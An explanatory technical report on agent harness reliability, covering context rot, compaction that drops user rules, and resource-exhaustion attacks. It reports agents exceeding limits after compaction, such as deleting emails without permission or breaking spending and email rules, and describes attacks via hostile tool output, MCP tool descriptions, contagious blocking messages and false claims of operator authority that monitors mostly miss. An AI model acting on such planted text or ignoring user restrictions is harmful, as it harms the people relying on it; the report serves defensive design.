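Evidence on missing tool results is more limited. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) kept the model fixed and gave agents poor, structured or hardened contexts. Agents hallucinated less when their context contained more evidence for their claims. But the three versions also differed in their tool descriptions and safety rules, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of missing evidence. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, and the study promotes a measurement tool of the same name.

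Two changes to the harness can make a model less likely to invent an answer. When the harness removes a page or a tool call fails, it can insert a notice such as "page 31 not supplied". It can also accept "not stated" as a valid answer. If the output format requires a number of days for every notice period, a model that never received the relevant page has no correct way to fill in the field.

### The Gemini Pokémon case

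An agent can also add false information to its own context. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google described an agent playing Pokémon that wrote errors about the game into its list of goals and progress summary. Because it kept rereading these notes, it pursued impossible or irrelevant goals, and the errors could take a very long time to clear.

A ToolHalla troubleshooting guide explains that models do not distinguish between information a user supplied and information they generated themselves. Once a guess is in the history, it appears alongside verified facts with nothing to mark it as a guess. This problem is often called context poisoning, though it can happen without an attacker.

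In the contract chain, the reader might guess a notice period of 90 days and save it in its notes. When the harness repeats the question an hour later, the model finds "90 days" in its input and repeats it. A faithfulness test would then pass the answer. Asking the same agent to confirm it wouldn't help either, because the agent still has the same notes.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* describes a similar "no-recovery bottleneck", in which agents deep into a task rarely detect and undo an early mistake. Notes are still worth keeping, as Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 improves its work by using its own notes. It is safer to store a source with each entry, such as the contract and page number, and to mark anything without a source as unconfirmed. The harness can then send the original page when the agent needs to check a claim.

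### A test with three conditions

A builder can measure both problems by asking the same questions under three conditions:

1. **Present:** the model receives only the passage that contains the answer.
2. **Buried:** the model receives the same passage inside an input as long as the agent handles in real use.
3. **Removed:** the model receives the long input with that passage replaced by an irrelevant one of the same length.

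Chroma's focused and full chat histories correspond to the first two conditions. The third resembles Roig's questions about missing facts. *Mirage Probes* (2026) similarly compares a model's responses with and without an image, because it is impossible to tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image.

The questions must be hard to guess. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models correctly answered 46.1% of questions about images without receiving the image. A notice period of 30 days is easy to guess, so a builder should change it to an unusual figure, such as 47 days, and make sure that figure appears nowhere else in the input. The passage's position should vary across the questions between the beginning, middle and end of the input. All three conditions need the same instructions, including permission to answer "not stated".

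For the first two conditions, the score is the share of correct answers. For the third, it is the share of answers that report the information as missing. The scores below are illustrative and describe four imaginary readers that each answered 100 questions per condition.

| Reader | Present: correct | Buried: correct | Removed: reported missing | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 96% | 95% | No large problem |
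| B | 98% | 71% | 94% | Context rot |
| C | 97% | 95% | 40% | Invention when evidence is missing |
| D | 68% | 66% | 93% | The task is too hard even with a short input |

Reader B needs shorter inputs, or a first step that copies out the relevant passage. Reader C needs notices marking missing material, and possibly a different model. Shorter inputs would do little for Reader D, which may need clearer questions or a more capable model. With 100 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the two-point gaps for A, C and D could easily be due to chance.

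The scores also give a rough estimate of how many answers will go wrong:

$$E = N\,[(1-m)(1-b) + m(1-r)]$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $m$ the share for which the evidence is missing, $b$ the buried score and $r$ the removed score. Suppose the chain asks for one notice period from each of sixty contracts, and three of the pages are missing. Reader B would give about 17 bad answers, and Reader C about 5. B may still be the safer choice, because if most of its bad answers are "not stated", the harness can detect them and ask again with a shorter input, whereas C's invented answers look like ordinary ones. The builder should therefore record wrong answers and "not stated" separately in the buried condition.

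The test doesn't have to cost much. A developer on AWS re:Post described five controlled experiments on context that took about 100 calls and cost about $4. Longer inputs cost more, and 200 calls of 150,000 tokens each would cost $300 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, not counting output. A builder can start with twenty questions and add more if the results are close.

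### Whether better models will solve the problem

There is strong reason for optimism about simple retrieval from long inputs. Even near a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors in finding one of eight similar items, while its predecessor missed about a quarter. The technology blogger Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long inputs. A builder who uses a model this good to look up single facts probably has little to gain from trimming a 100,000-token input.

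That result does not hold for every task or model. Tracking changes through a long text still seems harder than recall, and many chains use cheaper models for routine reading. A model's results at moderate lengths also poorly predict its results at extreme ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, seven of the 26 models moved at least two places in the ranking when the range grew from 128,000 tokens to one million. Builders should run the buried condition at the length their agents will reach, and repeat it whenever they change the model.

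Larger context windows help with missing evidence only when it was left out for lack of room. They let a harness keep pages it would otherwise have dropped, but they can't supply a scan that failed to upload or an amendment that nobody put in the file. Better training can make a model more likely to report that evidence is missing, and the removed condition measures whether it does.

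## Shortening an agent's history without losing rules and facts

The reader agent in the contract chain needed 208,000 tokens but had a 200,000-token window, and its history accounted for 30,000 of those tokens. If the harness replaced that history with a 3,000-token summary, the call would need 181,000 tokens and would fit. Engineers call this compaction, and many agent harnesses do it automatically.

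Compaction can also remove a rule that the agent still has to follow. Suppose a user tells the payment agent at the start of a session, "Don't pay any supplier whose bank details have changed until I confirm." Hours later, the harness replaces the history with a summary that lists the remaining payments but omits that instruction. The agent can then continue to work competently but pay a supplier whose bank details have changed without the user's confirmation.

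### The four steps of compaction

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version of compaction that runs in the developer's own software:

1. **Trigger:** After each response, the software adds up the tokens in use and compares the total with a threshold, which is 100,000 by default.
2. **Summary:** When the total passes the threshold, the software adds a message asking the model to summarise the work so far.
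3. **Replacement:** The software deletes the whole message history and puts the summary in its place.
4. **Continuation:** The model carries on from the summary as if it were the original conversation.

In Anthropic's example, an agent analysing a folder of files reaches about 100,000 tokens after roughly 50 exchanges, and compaction reduces the total to 2,000 or 3,000. The summary records that the agent has analysed 52 files, along with its findings, the remaining work and the user's preferred report format. The context no longer contains the text of the files, but the agent can open them again.

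The trigger for compaction varies between products. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the British government institute's testing software Inspect, gives a default of 90% of the context window. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. A developer can also compact at natural boundaries in the work, such as after every few support tickets, which is Anthropic's example. The reader could compact after each contract, so that no summary covers a half-read one.

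Automatic compaction depends on an accurate token count. Anthropic warns that when Claude uses web search or other tools on Anthropic's servers, the software may count the same text several times. In one example, it counts a conversation of about 63,000 tokens as 334,400 and triggers compaction far too early.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer version of compaction that can keep the most recent turns word for word and write the summary in the background while the agent works. OpenAI's compaction returns an encrypted item that people can't read, so a developer can't search it for a missing rule. The safest course is to send important rules again as ordinary text.

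### How much a summary keeps

Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they replace. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on inputs from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The average summary grew from 981 tokens (48% of the input) to 3,015 (3%).

Cim and colleagues conclude that asking for more detail in a summary has little effect, but their own figures are less clear-cut. On one set of questions, gpt-oss-120B's summaries grew from 0.8% of a 96,000-token input to 4.2% when the prompt asked for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one.

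Summaries also vary from run to run. When the researchers had each model summarise the same history ten times, the length and content changed, generally more for long inputs. Finding every rule in one summary is therefore weak evidence that the next will include them all. Splitting the history into blocks and summarising each one preserved more information and improved answers to later questions, but the models had to write more text.

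### Other ways to shorten a history

*Beyond Token Savings* (2026) separates three choices that most products bundle together: how to shorten an agent's history, when to do it and how much to remove. Summarizing is only one of the ways to shorten it.

| Method | What the harness does | What happens to a rule given at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Replaces older history with a summary | It survives if the summary repeats it |
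| Dropping old turns | Deletes the oldest messages | It goes first, unless the harness protects it |
| Clearing tool results | Replaces old tool output with a short notice | It survives in a message but not in cleared tool output |
| Storing material in files | Moves text to a file the agent can open | It survives, but the agent has to read the file |
| Starting fresh | Begins a new history from a written record | It survives if the record includes it |

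Dropping old turns takes the least compute of any method because it needs no extra model call, but it removes decisions and facts regardless of their importance.

Clearing tool results is more selective. By default, Anthropic's version starts at 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each older result with a notice. Developers can exempt particular tools, such as one that loads the agent's payment policy. Clearing makes the next call more expensive because the provider can no longer reuse its stored processing of the earlier text, so it's better to clear a lot at once than a little at every turn.

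Material in a file remains available in full, but an agent that has lost a rule may not know to look it up. Inspect and Anthropic's memory tool both warn the model before removing text so that it can save what it needs. The model still has to judge what will matter later, as it does when it writes a summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods in one coding harness, on tasks that took hours, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding software from scratch. No method clearly beat an ordinary summary. On the research papers, summarising and also clearing older tool output did about as well as summarising alone. Saving the full history to a file didn't help Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That drop is weak evidence of harm because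 it comes from only two runs on each of three papers.

Starting fresh suits work that divides into similar items. For each contract, the harness could start a new conversation with the same instructions, a table of the terms extracted so far and the contract itself. Anthropic advises against compaction for tasks that need exact values for many variables, and this task needs the prices and notice periods of sixty suppliers. A table stored outside the model's history keeps those values exact however often the harness shortens the conversation.

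### Seven models, nine rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when compaction removes a rule. Each test session began with a rule, then a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that would break the rule if the agent simply did as asked. A program then checked the agent's final tool call, such as an email or a purchase, without carrying it out.

Five of the nine tasks used rules an organisation might set for itself. The agent was not allowed to email anyone outside the company, write emails in a language other than English, send status reports by email, change a database outside an approved region or spend more than $100. The other four used general safety norms against deleting a live database, reading a secret login key, disclosing a social security number and switching off security logs.

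Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. Besides plain compaction, the conditions included sessions with no rule, with the rule in full view and with a protective measure. Two conditions tested hostile content, which can also make a rule disappear.

| Model | No rule | Rule visible | Rule stated, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
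| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The percentages are the share of episodes in which the agent broke the rule. No model broke it while it was visible, but after compaction the overall rate was 30%. DeepSeek had more violations after compaction (16 in 27 episodes) than with no rule at all (10 in 27). Chen suggests that the summary made the forbidden request look like a normal next step, but with so few episodes the difference may be due to chance. The evidence for the overall rise is much stronger, since a larger run with five of the models found an increase of 37 percentage points, plus or minus about six.

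Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes in which the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 in which the summary dropped it. Another model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. These figures come from five models and include the sessions with hostile content. When three judges rechecked 81 episodes, the rates were 0% and 40%.

Violations of organisation-specific rules rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms. Models learn in training to refuse requests for secret keys or social security numbers, but they don't learn that a particular company forbids purchases over $100. A safety test that covers only widely shared norms would therefore miss most of the problem. The rule about changed bank details is organisation-specific, so it is in the more vulnerable group.

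Context rot does not explain these results. GLM never broke the rule when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen restored the rule to the same summary.

Shorter summaries also lost more rules and led to more violations. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the rate was 28%. Chen deliberately used a tight limit in the main experiment, so the 30% violation rate there does not predict the rate for a product that writes summaries of several thousand tokens. But repeated compaction can undo the advantage of a longer summary. Violations reached 78% after four rounds.

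Chen also compared ways of shortening the history. Keeping only the latest turns was the worst, with violations at 38%. Also keeping the oldest turn brought the rate to 0%, because that turn contained the rule. This method would not protect a rule that a user added halfway through.

### When one model acts on another's summary

In a separate experiment, Chen had three models write summaries and three models act on them, using only the organisation-specific rules:

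| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rule in 1 of 15 episodes (7%) when it worked from its own summaries and in 8 of 15 (53%) when it worked from DeepSeek's. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. GLM seemed safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries, not because it had any special ability to follow a rule it never received.

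Both the model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it affected how often the rule was broken, though the summariser had the larger effect. When both models worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude. Chen's conclusion that violations follow the summariser and not the acting model is therefore too strong.

This experiment closely resembles a handoff, because the analyst agent depends on the reader's summary as GLM depended on DeepSeek's. A team that tests each agent only on its own summaries may therefore approve a chain that fails when the agents work together. The test should use the same pairs of models as the live system.

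Such pairs also occur inside a single agent when a different model, usually a cheaper one, writes the summaries. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains how to set this up. When Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced research papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18.

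The harness can affect rule-breaking as much as the model does. In Chen's main test, GLM broke no rules after compaction, but it broke rules in 14 of 20 episodes when Chen used the summarising component of LangMem, a widely available memory library.

### Why task scores can stay the same

Salle and colleagues found that compaction often doesn't make the best agents worse at their work, even though it removes so much. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed either. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse on research papers at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60.

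The summaries also left out rules. The agents that rebuilt software had three: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary drew on the last one, so a missing rule had little chance of returning. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

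The scores held because the agents could recover what they needed for the task. An agent that forgot the code it had written could open the file on disk, but the rules appeared only in the first message. The benchmark also scored the finished program by running tests on it, and those tests can't detect whether the agent still knew it wasn't allowed to use the internet.

The same pattern appeared in real work. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions between people and agents and checked which survived the next summary. Only 6% of the instructions about what to build disappeared, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The software-building tests lost constraints even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for those that should persist. The researchers suggest that restrictions get lost because models write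 down what they need to continue a task, and they can continue it without the restrictions.

These experiments don't show that losing rules caused agents to cheat. Some agents broke the rules of the software task, but they started before the first compaction. An agent that is already copying the original program may also be less likely to repeat the rule against copying.

Training can improve summaries without fixing this problem. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve tasks and to summarise its own history. It solved 66.4% of problems on a standard test of software repairs, 6.6 points more than the original model with ordinary compaction. That score measures task success, as do the software scores above. Similarly, in the contract chain, a test that compares extracted prices with the correct ones could stay near 100% even if the payment agent loses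 every restriction on paying.

### Instructions that users give along the way

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied side constraints, which are instructions that limit how an agent does its job. The researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

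Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number to 13. The summary could still describe the task as deleting emails, so the agent may have received two conflicting messages. Restoring a rule therefore makes violations less likely but doesn't eliminate them.

Across a wider set of tests, summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping the last five turns preserved almost none, since the instruction usually came at the start. Three other factors made a difference:

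- **Length:** The best results were around 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens, and retention fell as the history grew to 100,000.
- **Position:** In one set of tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the beginning of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end.
- **Wording:** Labelling an instruction as important raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summarising prompt.

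The 17% average is much lower than the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions, and the higher figure is probably a better guide to coding with a strong model. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and inserted short instructions into long conversations about other things. A summariser could easily mistake these instructions for leftovers from an earlier topic. But no method kept more than 29% of the 126 real instructions they tested from software bug reports.

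Wang and colleagues changed the summarising prompt to ask that every lasting instruction be preserved. Retention in long chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B, which was still not enough.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Summarising removes the rules, so the simplest remedy is not to summarise them. In constraint pinning, the harness stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. It also checks at each step that the rule is still there. In the main experiment, Chen found no violations with pinning on any of the seven models, with or without hostile content. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

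Pinning did not make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase below the limit, when the rule was pinned, compared with 90% when the rule was in an unshortened history.

Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well, because harnesses usually send that prompt in full with every call. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. The company that runs the agent can put its standing rules in the system prompt. But a user who adds a restriction mid-session normally can't edit that prompt, so the harness needs to keep the restriction somewhere else.

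Wang and colleagues built a system in which a small model reads each user message as it arrives, looks for instructions that should continue to apply, and adds them to a list that the harness attaches to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of instructions. In tests with two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time, correct behaviour rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra processing took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

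This method missed about 12% of instructions that restrict actions, which are the most important ones for a payment agent. It reads only users' messages, so it would not find a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool. The published version adds instructions to a list and removes duplicates, but has no step for deleting an instruction that the user later withdraws. A builder could show users the list and let them correct it.

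Pinning can also fail. Chen found that agents followed the rule when it was one of 16 on the list, and almost always followed it when a tool result contained a false notice that it no longer applied. But they broke it 17% of the time when recent text in the conversation falsely claimed the operator's authority to cancel it. Labelling the rule as one that conversation and tool content could not override reduced this only to 10%. The model can't reliably tell genuine instructions from false ones when both reach it as text, so changes to pinned rules should come through a separate channel, such as a settings page that requires a login.

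A harness can pin only what someone can state, such as "Don't pay a supplier whose bank details have changed." An understanding of which suppliers to treat gently, built up over twenty messages, is harder to store.

### Checking a summary before using it

Facts need protection too, and it is harder to list in advance which ones will matter. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent that was checking three candidate answers to a question. The summary left out Tom, the right answer, and the agent never returned to him. In another case, a coding agent had to remove a function from one file and leave it in another. The summary listed the task as removing the function everywhere, and doing so broke the program. Omissions like the one in the first case made up about 90% of the failures.

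These errors are difficult to catch after the switch, because the agent then behaves consistently with the faulty summary. Slipstream avoids this by letting the agent continue with its full history while the summary is being written. A judging model then checks the summary against the agent's latest steps, to see whether it supports the same plan and contains the facts the agent has just used. If something is missing, the system repairs the summary before switching to it.

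Chen and colleagues tested Slipstream with two open models on coding and web research. It raised success rates by 1.3 to 8.8 points compared with ordinary compaction, and cut running time by 11% to 40% because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary. Writing the summary in the background without the judge saved time but did not improve accuracy. The judge could be a much smaller model than the agent, and it rejected only 1% to 9% of summaries.

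The check covers only the agent's next few steps, about two in web research and four in coding. In the coding tests, around 12% of errors first appeared after that. The check is especially likely to miss standing rules. If the next supplier with changed bank details is forty payments away, nothing in the next four steps will depend on the rule, and the judge could approve a summary that omits it. Validation is better for protecting facts in current use, and works best alongside pinning.

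Developers can make a similar comparison before deploying a system. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) runs the same agent from the same point with different versions of its context, then compares the results. This shows which missing details cause a task to fail and which only create extra work for the agent, so developers can adjust the summarising instructions.

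### What to keep word for word

*Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) proposes a sensible way to combine these methods. The harness can keep an item unchanged, summarise it, replace it with a pointer to a stored copy, or drop it. It keeps the exact text of any item that might not be recoverable later.

| Item in the contract chain | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules and users' restrictions | Keep exactly | A summary may omit them, and no file contains them |
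| Prices, notice periods and account numbers | Keep exactly, in a table | A small change makes them wrong |
| Full text of each contract | Replace with a pointer | The agent can open the document again |
| Reasons for reading an unclear clause a certain way | Summarise | The conclusion matters more than the wording |
| Search results that led nowhere | Drop, with a short note | The note stops the agent from repeating the search |

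If each supplier's terms take 100 tokens, the table for all sixty takes 6,000 tokens, or 3% of a 200,000-token window, and it keeps the figures exact.

The rule about bank details also belongs in the payment tool. The tool can compare the account number with the previous one and refuse the transfer until the user confirms any change. This check works even if every summary omits the rule or an agent receives the rule and ignores it.

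## Limiting what hostile content can make agents consume

A harness with a careful token budget can still run out of tokens if an outsider controls how much text the agents receive. This is called a resource-exhaustion attack. The text it uses may contain no false claims or forbidden requests, so a filter that looks for harmful content may miss it.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker here controls something an agent reads, such as a web page, a document, a tool's reply or the messages of one agent in the chain, but can't change the harness, the models or the other agents' instructions. A supplier in the contract chain could be such an attacker if it writes its own contract and runs the price portal that the reader agent consults. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar attacker, who controls only the replies of a remote tool the agent already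 has permission to use.

Such an attacker has four main ways to waste tokens:

| Mechanism | Example in the contract chain | What uses up the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool output | The price portal returns a huge page instead of one price | The next call has to read all of it |
| Persistent content | The page stays in the reader's history | Every later call reads it again |
| False errors | The portal reports a timeout on every request | The reader keeps repeating the request |
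| Blocking messages | A hijacked agent sends the others repetitive work | Several agents do work that nobody needs |

### The arithmetic of re-reading

If a text of $p$ tokens enters the history and $k$ later calls include it, those calls read

$$p \times k$$

extra input tokens. A text of 128 KiB has about 131,000 characters, or roughly 32,000 tokens at four characters each. Ten later calls would re-read about 320,000 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's standard input price of $10 per million tokens, that costs $3.20, before any discount for text the provider has cached from an earlier call.

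The total grows much faster if the tool adds a new text on every call. Zhang and colleagues give the total input over $N$ calls as

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

where $P$ is the starting prompt and $T$ the length of each reply. With replies of 32,000 tokens, ten calls read 1.44 million tokens of tool output and twenty calls read 6.08 million. The largest single call in the longer run contains 608,000 tokens of tool output, which fits in a one-million-token window. A context window limits the size of each call but doesn't limit what a whole session can spend.

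Across 243 sessions with six families of models, Zhang and colleagues found that total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call in the most extreme case. The ratio is so high partly because the sessions began with prompts of two to ten tokens, so the dollar costs are easier to interpret. Attack sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive ordinary session cost $0.025. At the average attack cost, a thousand attack sessions a day would come to $820.

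### From extra tokens to an unfinished task

The extra text can cause an overflow directly. After the reader's developers moved one contract to a separate call, the remaining call had 8,000 tokens to spare. A planted text of 32,000 tokens would push it over the limit again, and the service would reject the call, drop part of the input or cut the answer short.

A model with a larger window can read the text, but it may run out of token budget. Suppose the company allows the reader one million tokens for a batch of suppliers. Three planted texts, each re-read ten times, would use 960,000. The reader would stop before reading most of the batch, and if the harness passed on its partial table without a warning, the analyst agent would compare only the suppliers in it. Without a spending limit, the reader might finish, but the company would pay for the wasted tokens.

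### Correct answers at hundreds of times the cost

An attack can also leave the answer intact. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (January 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues altered only the descriptions and messages of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools. The altered tool presented a simple lookup as a procedure with several steps, asked the agent for a long piece of text at each step, and returned the genuine result after the last one.

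The researchers tested six models on 464 queries. Under attack, the models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. Seed-32B wrote more tokens under attack than Mistral Large but had the smallest multiple, about 66, because its normal answers were longer. The multiple therefore depends as much on the length of a model's normal answers as on the attack.

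Most answers were still correct. In one test set, Llama 3.3 70B normally completed 98.1% of the tasks. Under attack, it followed the drawn-out procedure and still answered correctly in 96.2% of cases. In the other tests, that figure ranged from 76% to 94%. A verifier agent that checked only the final answer would approve nearly all of this work.

Other users' work on the same hardware also slowed to about half its usual speed, because the attacked sessions filled up to 74% of the memory that holds models' context, compared with less than 1% normally.

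Safety models that examined the full record of each session flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Limits on tokens and tool calls capped consumption, but most attacks still worked within those limits by using up much of the allowance. The tasks were simulated, with one tool each, and the models were mostly open, so the exact rates may not apply to the best models of late 2026. A practical step for builders is to record how many tokens and tool calls each kind of task normally uses. A price lookup that suddenly takes six calls and 60,000 tokens deserves attention even if it returns the correct price.

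### False errors and missing limits

Agents need to retry because real tools fail. An attacker can exploit this by faking a timeout, and the damage depends on how well the harness limits retries.

Many harnesses do a poor job of limiting what agents consume. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 software frameworks between 2023 and 2026. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Khan looked only for cases of overspending, so the reports show how overspending happens but not how often.

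Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Those projects are under 1% of the total, but the scan could find only loops visible in the code, so it would miss an agent that makes no progress because it misunderstands its task.

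The main agent frameworks already let developers limit the number of rounds, but Hou and colleagues explain that developers leave these limits out, set them ineffectively or put them outside the loop. In one project, Bisheng, a loop with no maximum number of rounds continued for as long as the model requested another web search, and it added every result to the history. The web pages the model read could therefore influence when the loop stopped.

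Retry limits can also multiply when they are nested. If a tool call, the agent that makes it and the whole chain each allow three attempts, the system can call a permanently broken tool 27 times. The harness therefore needs to keep a single count of attempts for the whole task.

### Messages that block other agents

Research on stalling agents goes back at least to 2024, when *Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues) used planted instructions to trap agents in loops. In 144 simulated test cases, agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 15.3% of tasks normally and 59.4% under attack. For GPT-4, the failure rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1%.

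In those cases the instructions were part of the user's own request, which an outsider usually can't edit. The attack was much less effective through outside content. It trapped an email agent in 20% of tests when planted in incoming email, and never trapped a data-analysis agent when planted in a data file. But when the researchers controlled the data-analysis agent and used its output to attack the email agent, they succeeded in 80% of tests. An agent that resists hostile documents may therefore still be vulnerable to output from another agent that an attacker controls.

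*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blocking attack that spreads between agents. An agent that receives the hostile message keeps repeating it to itself and sends it to its neighbours, until every agent within reach may be stuck. In groups of ten, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of agents, depending on the model and framework. When the agents formed a chain, each able to talk only to the next, it blocked 78% to 88%, usually within about six turns. A monitoring model that read the conversation intercepted fewer than a quarter of the attacks.

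CORBA did not consistently outperform a cruder attack that told agents to repeat their last action. With five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in the AutoGen framework, CORBA blocked 22% and the cruder attack 74%. The agents could also send each other any text. The contract chain could be much stricter and let the reader send the analyst only a table of prices, dates and periods. A message of instructions would then fail the format check, unless the table had a column for free-text notes.

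Both studies used models that are now very old, and newer evidence is patchy. In the six-agent tests from 2026, one agent's long-winded output still crowded out another's instructions. AgentDoS, a testing tool that Zhang and colleagues discuss, found 36 resource-exhaustion weaknesses in 16 of 20 open-source agents. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) ran 975 pairs of tasks on three systems that agents use to communicate, but excluded attacks that rely on volume alone. How far contagious blocking would spread among current models is largely unknown.

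### Why simple caps fall short

Every chain should cap the size of tool output, the number of retries and total spending, but any of these caps can let an attack through or stop legitimate work.

A size cap has to admit the largest document the agent legitimately needs. The contracts in the reader's batch have 16,000 tokens each, so its cap could be no lower than about 64 KiB. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single planted text of that size raised an agent's average use from 179,400 to 285,500 tokens per task, an increase of 59%. An attacker can also send several texts that each stay under the cap. If the harness cuts off anything longer than the cap, it will also truncate the occasional long contract.

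Limits on repetition can also block legitimate work. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five tool-using turns in a row stopped all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed 8 to 12 steps. When they applied the limit only if the history was also growing suspiciously fast, it stopped none of them.

The same researchers compared two spending limits on 24 legitimate workflows. With a fixed cap of $0.10, the agent completed 13. The other cap started at $0.10 and rose to at most $0.16 as ordinary software confirmed that the agent had reached set milestones. With that cap, the agent completed 22. Part of the gain must come from the larger budget, but how much is unclear because the researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16. Tying the extra money to confirmed progress still makes sense, since an agent stuck in a loop would never receive it.

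Deleting old tool output reduces re-reading but can remove facts the agent needs. In another experiment, keeping the output in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting it or replacing it with a short list of facts. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only 2 with each of two providers when the output was deleted, but 10 and 11 when it was replaced with fact lists. Ordinary software extracted these lists without another model call.

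Combining limits works better. Zhang and colleagues checked prompt size, growth, repeated tool use and spending before each call, which would have stopped all 41 recorded attacks in their test. The growth check caught most of them, with false alarms in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. Because recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, the researchers also built attack sequences that grew slowly enough to avoid the growth check. One of the other limits caught each of these, at a cost of no more than about $0.11.

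Agents that run in parallel can also overspend a shared budget. Two of them can check the balance at the same moment, both see enough money for one call, and both spend it. Khan found this pattern in 11 incidents. In a test that reproduced it, the unprotected program overspent in all 30 runs, while a program that let only one agent at a time update the balance never did.

### How Bounded Autonomy works

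*Bounded Autonomy*, published in November 2026, combines budgets with checks on progress. It gives control to a trusted program called the Host, which the agent can't alter. Part of the Host, the Gateway, handles every call to a model or tool.

Before work starts, the Host divides the job into subtasks and records their dependencies in a fixed task graph. Each subtask has its own permitted tools, completion test and token budget. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but can't create new subtasks, because each would bring a new token budget. The Host counts a subtask as complete only after confirming the result in a trusted source, such as an order database, rather than relying on the agent's statement that it has finished.

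The Host then replaces the conversation from that subtask with a short structured handoff, which it builds by fixed rules without calling a model. Planted text therefore does not automatically carry over into the agent's next subtask. If the necessary facts don't fit in the handoff, the Host rejects it or raises an exception instead of silently shortening it.

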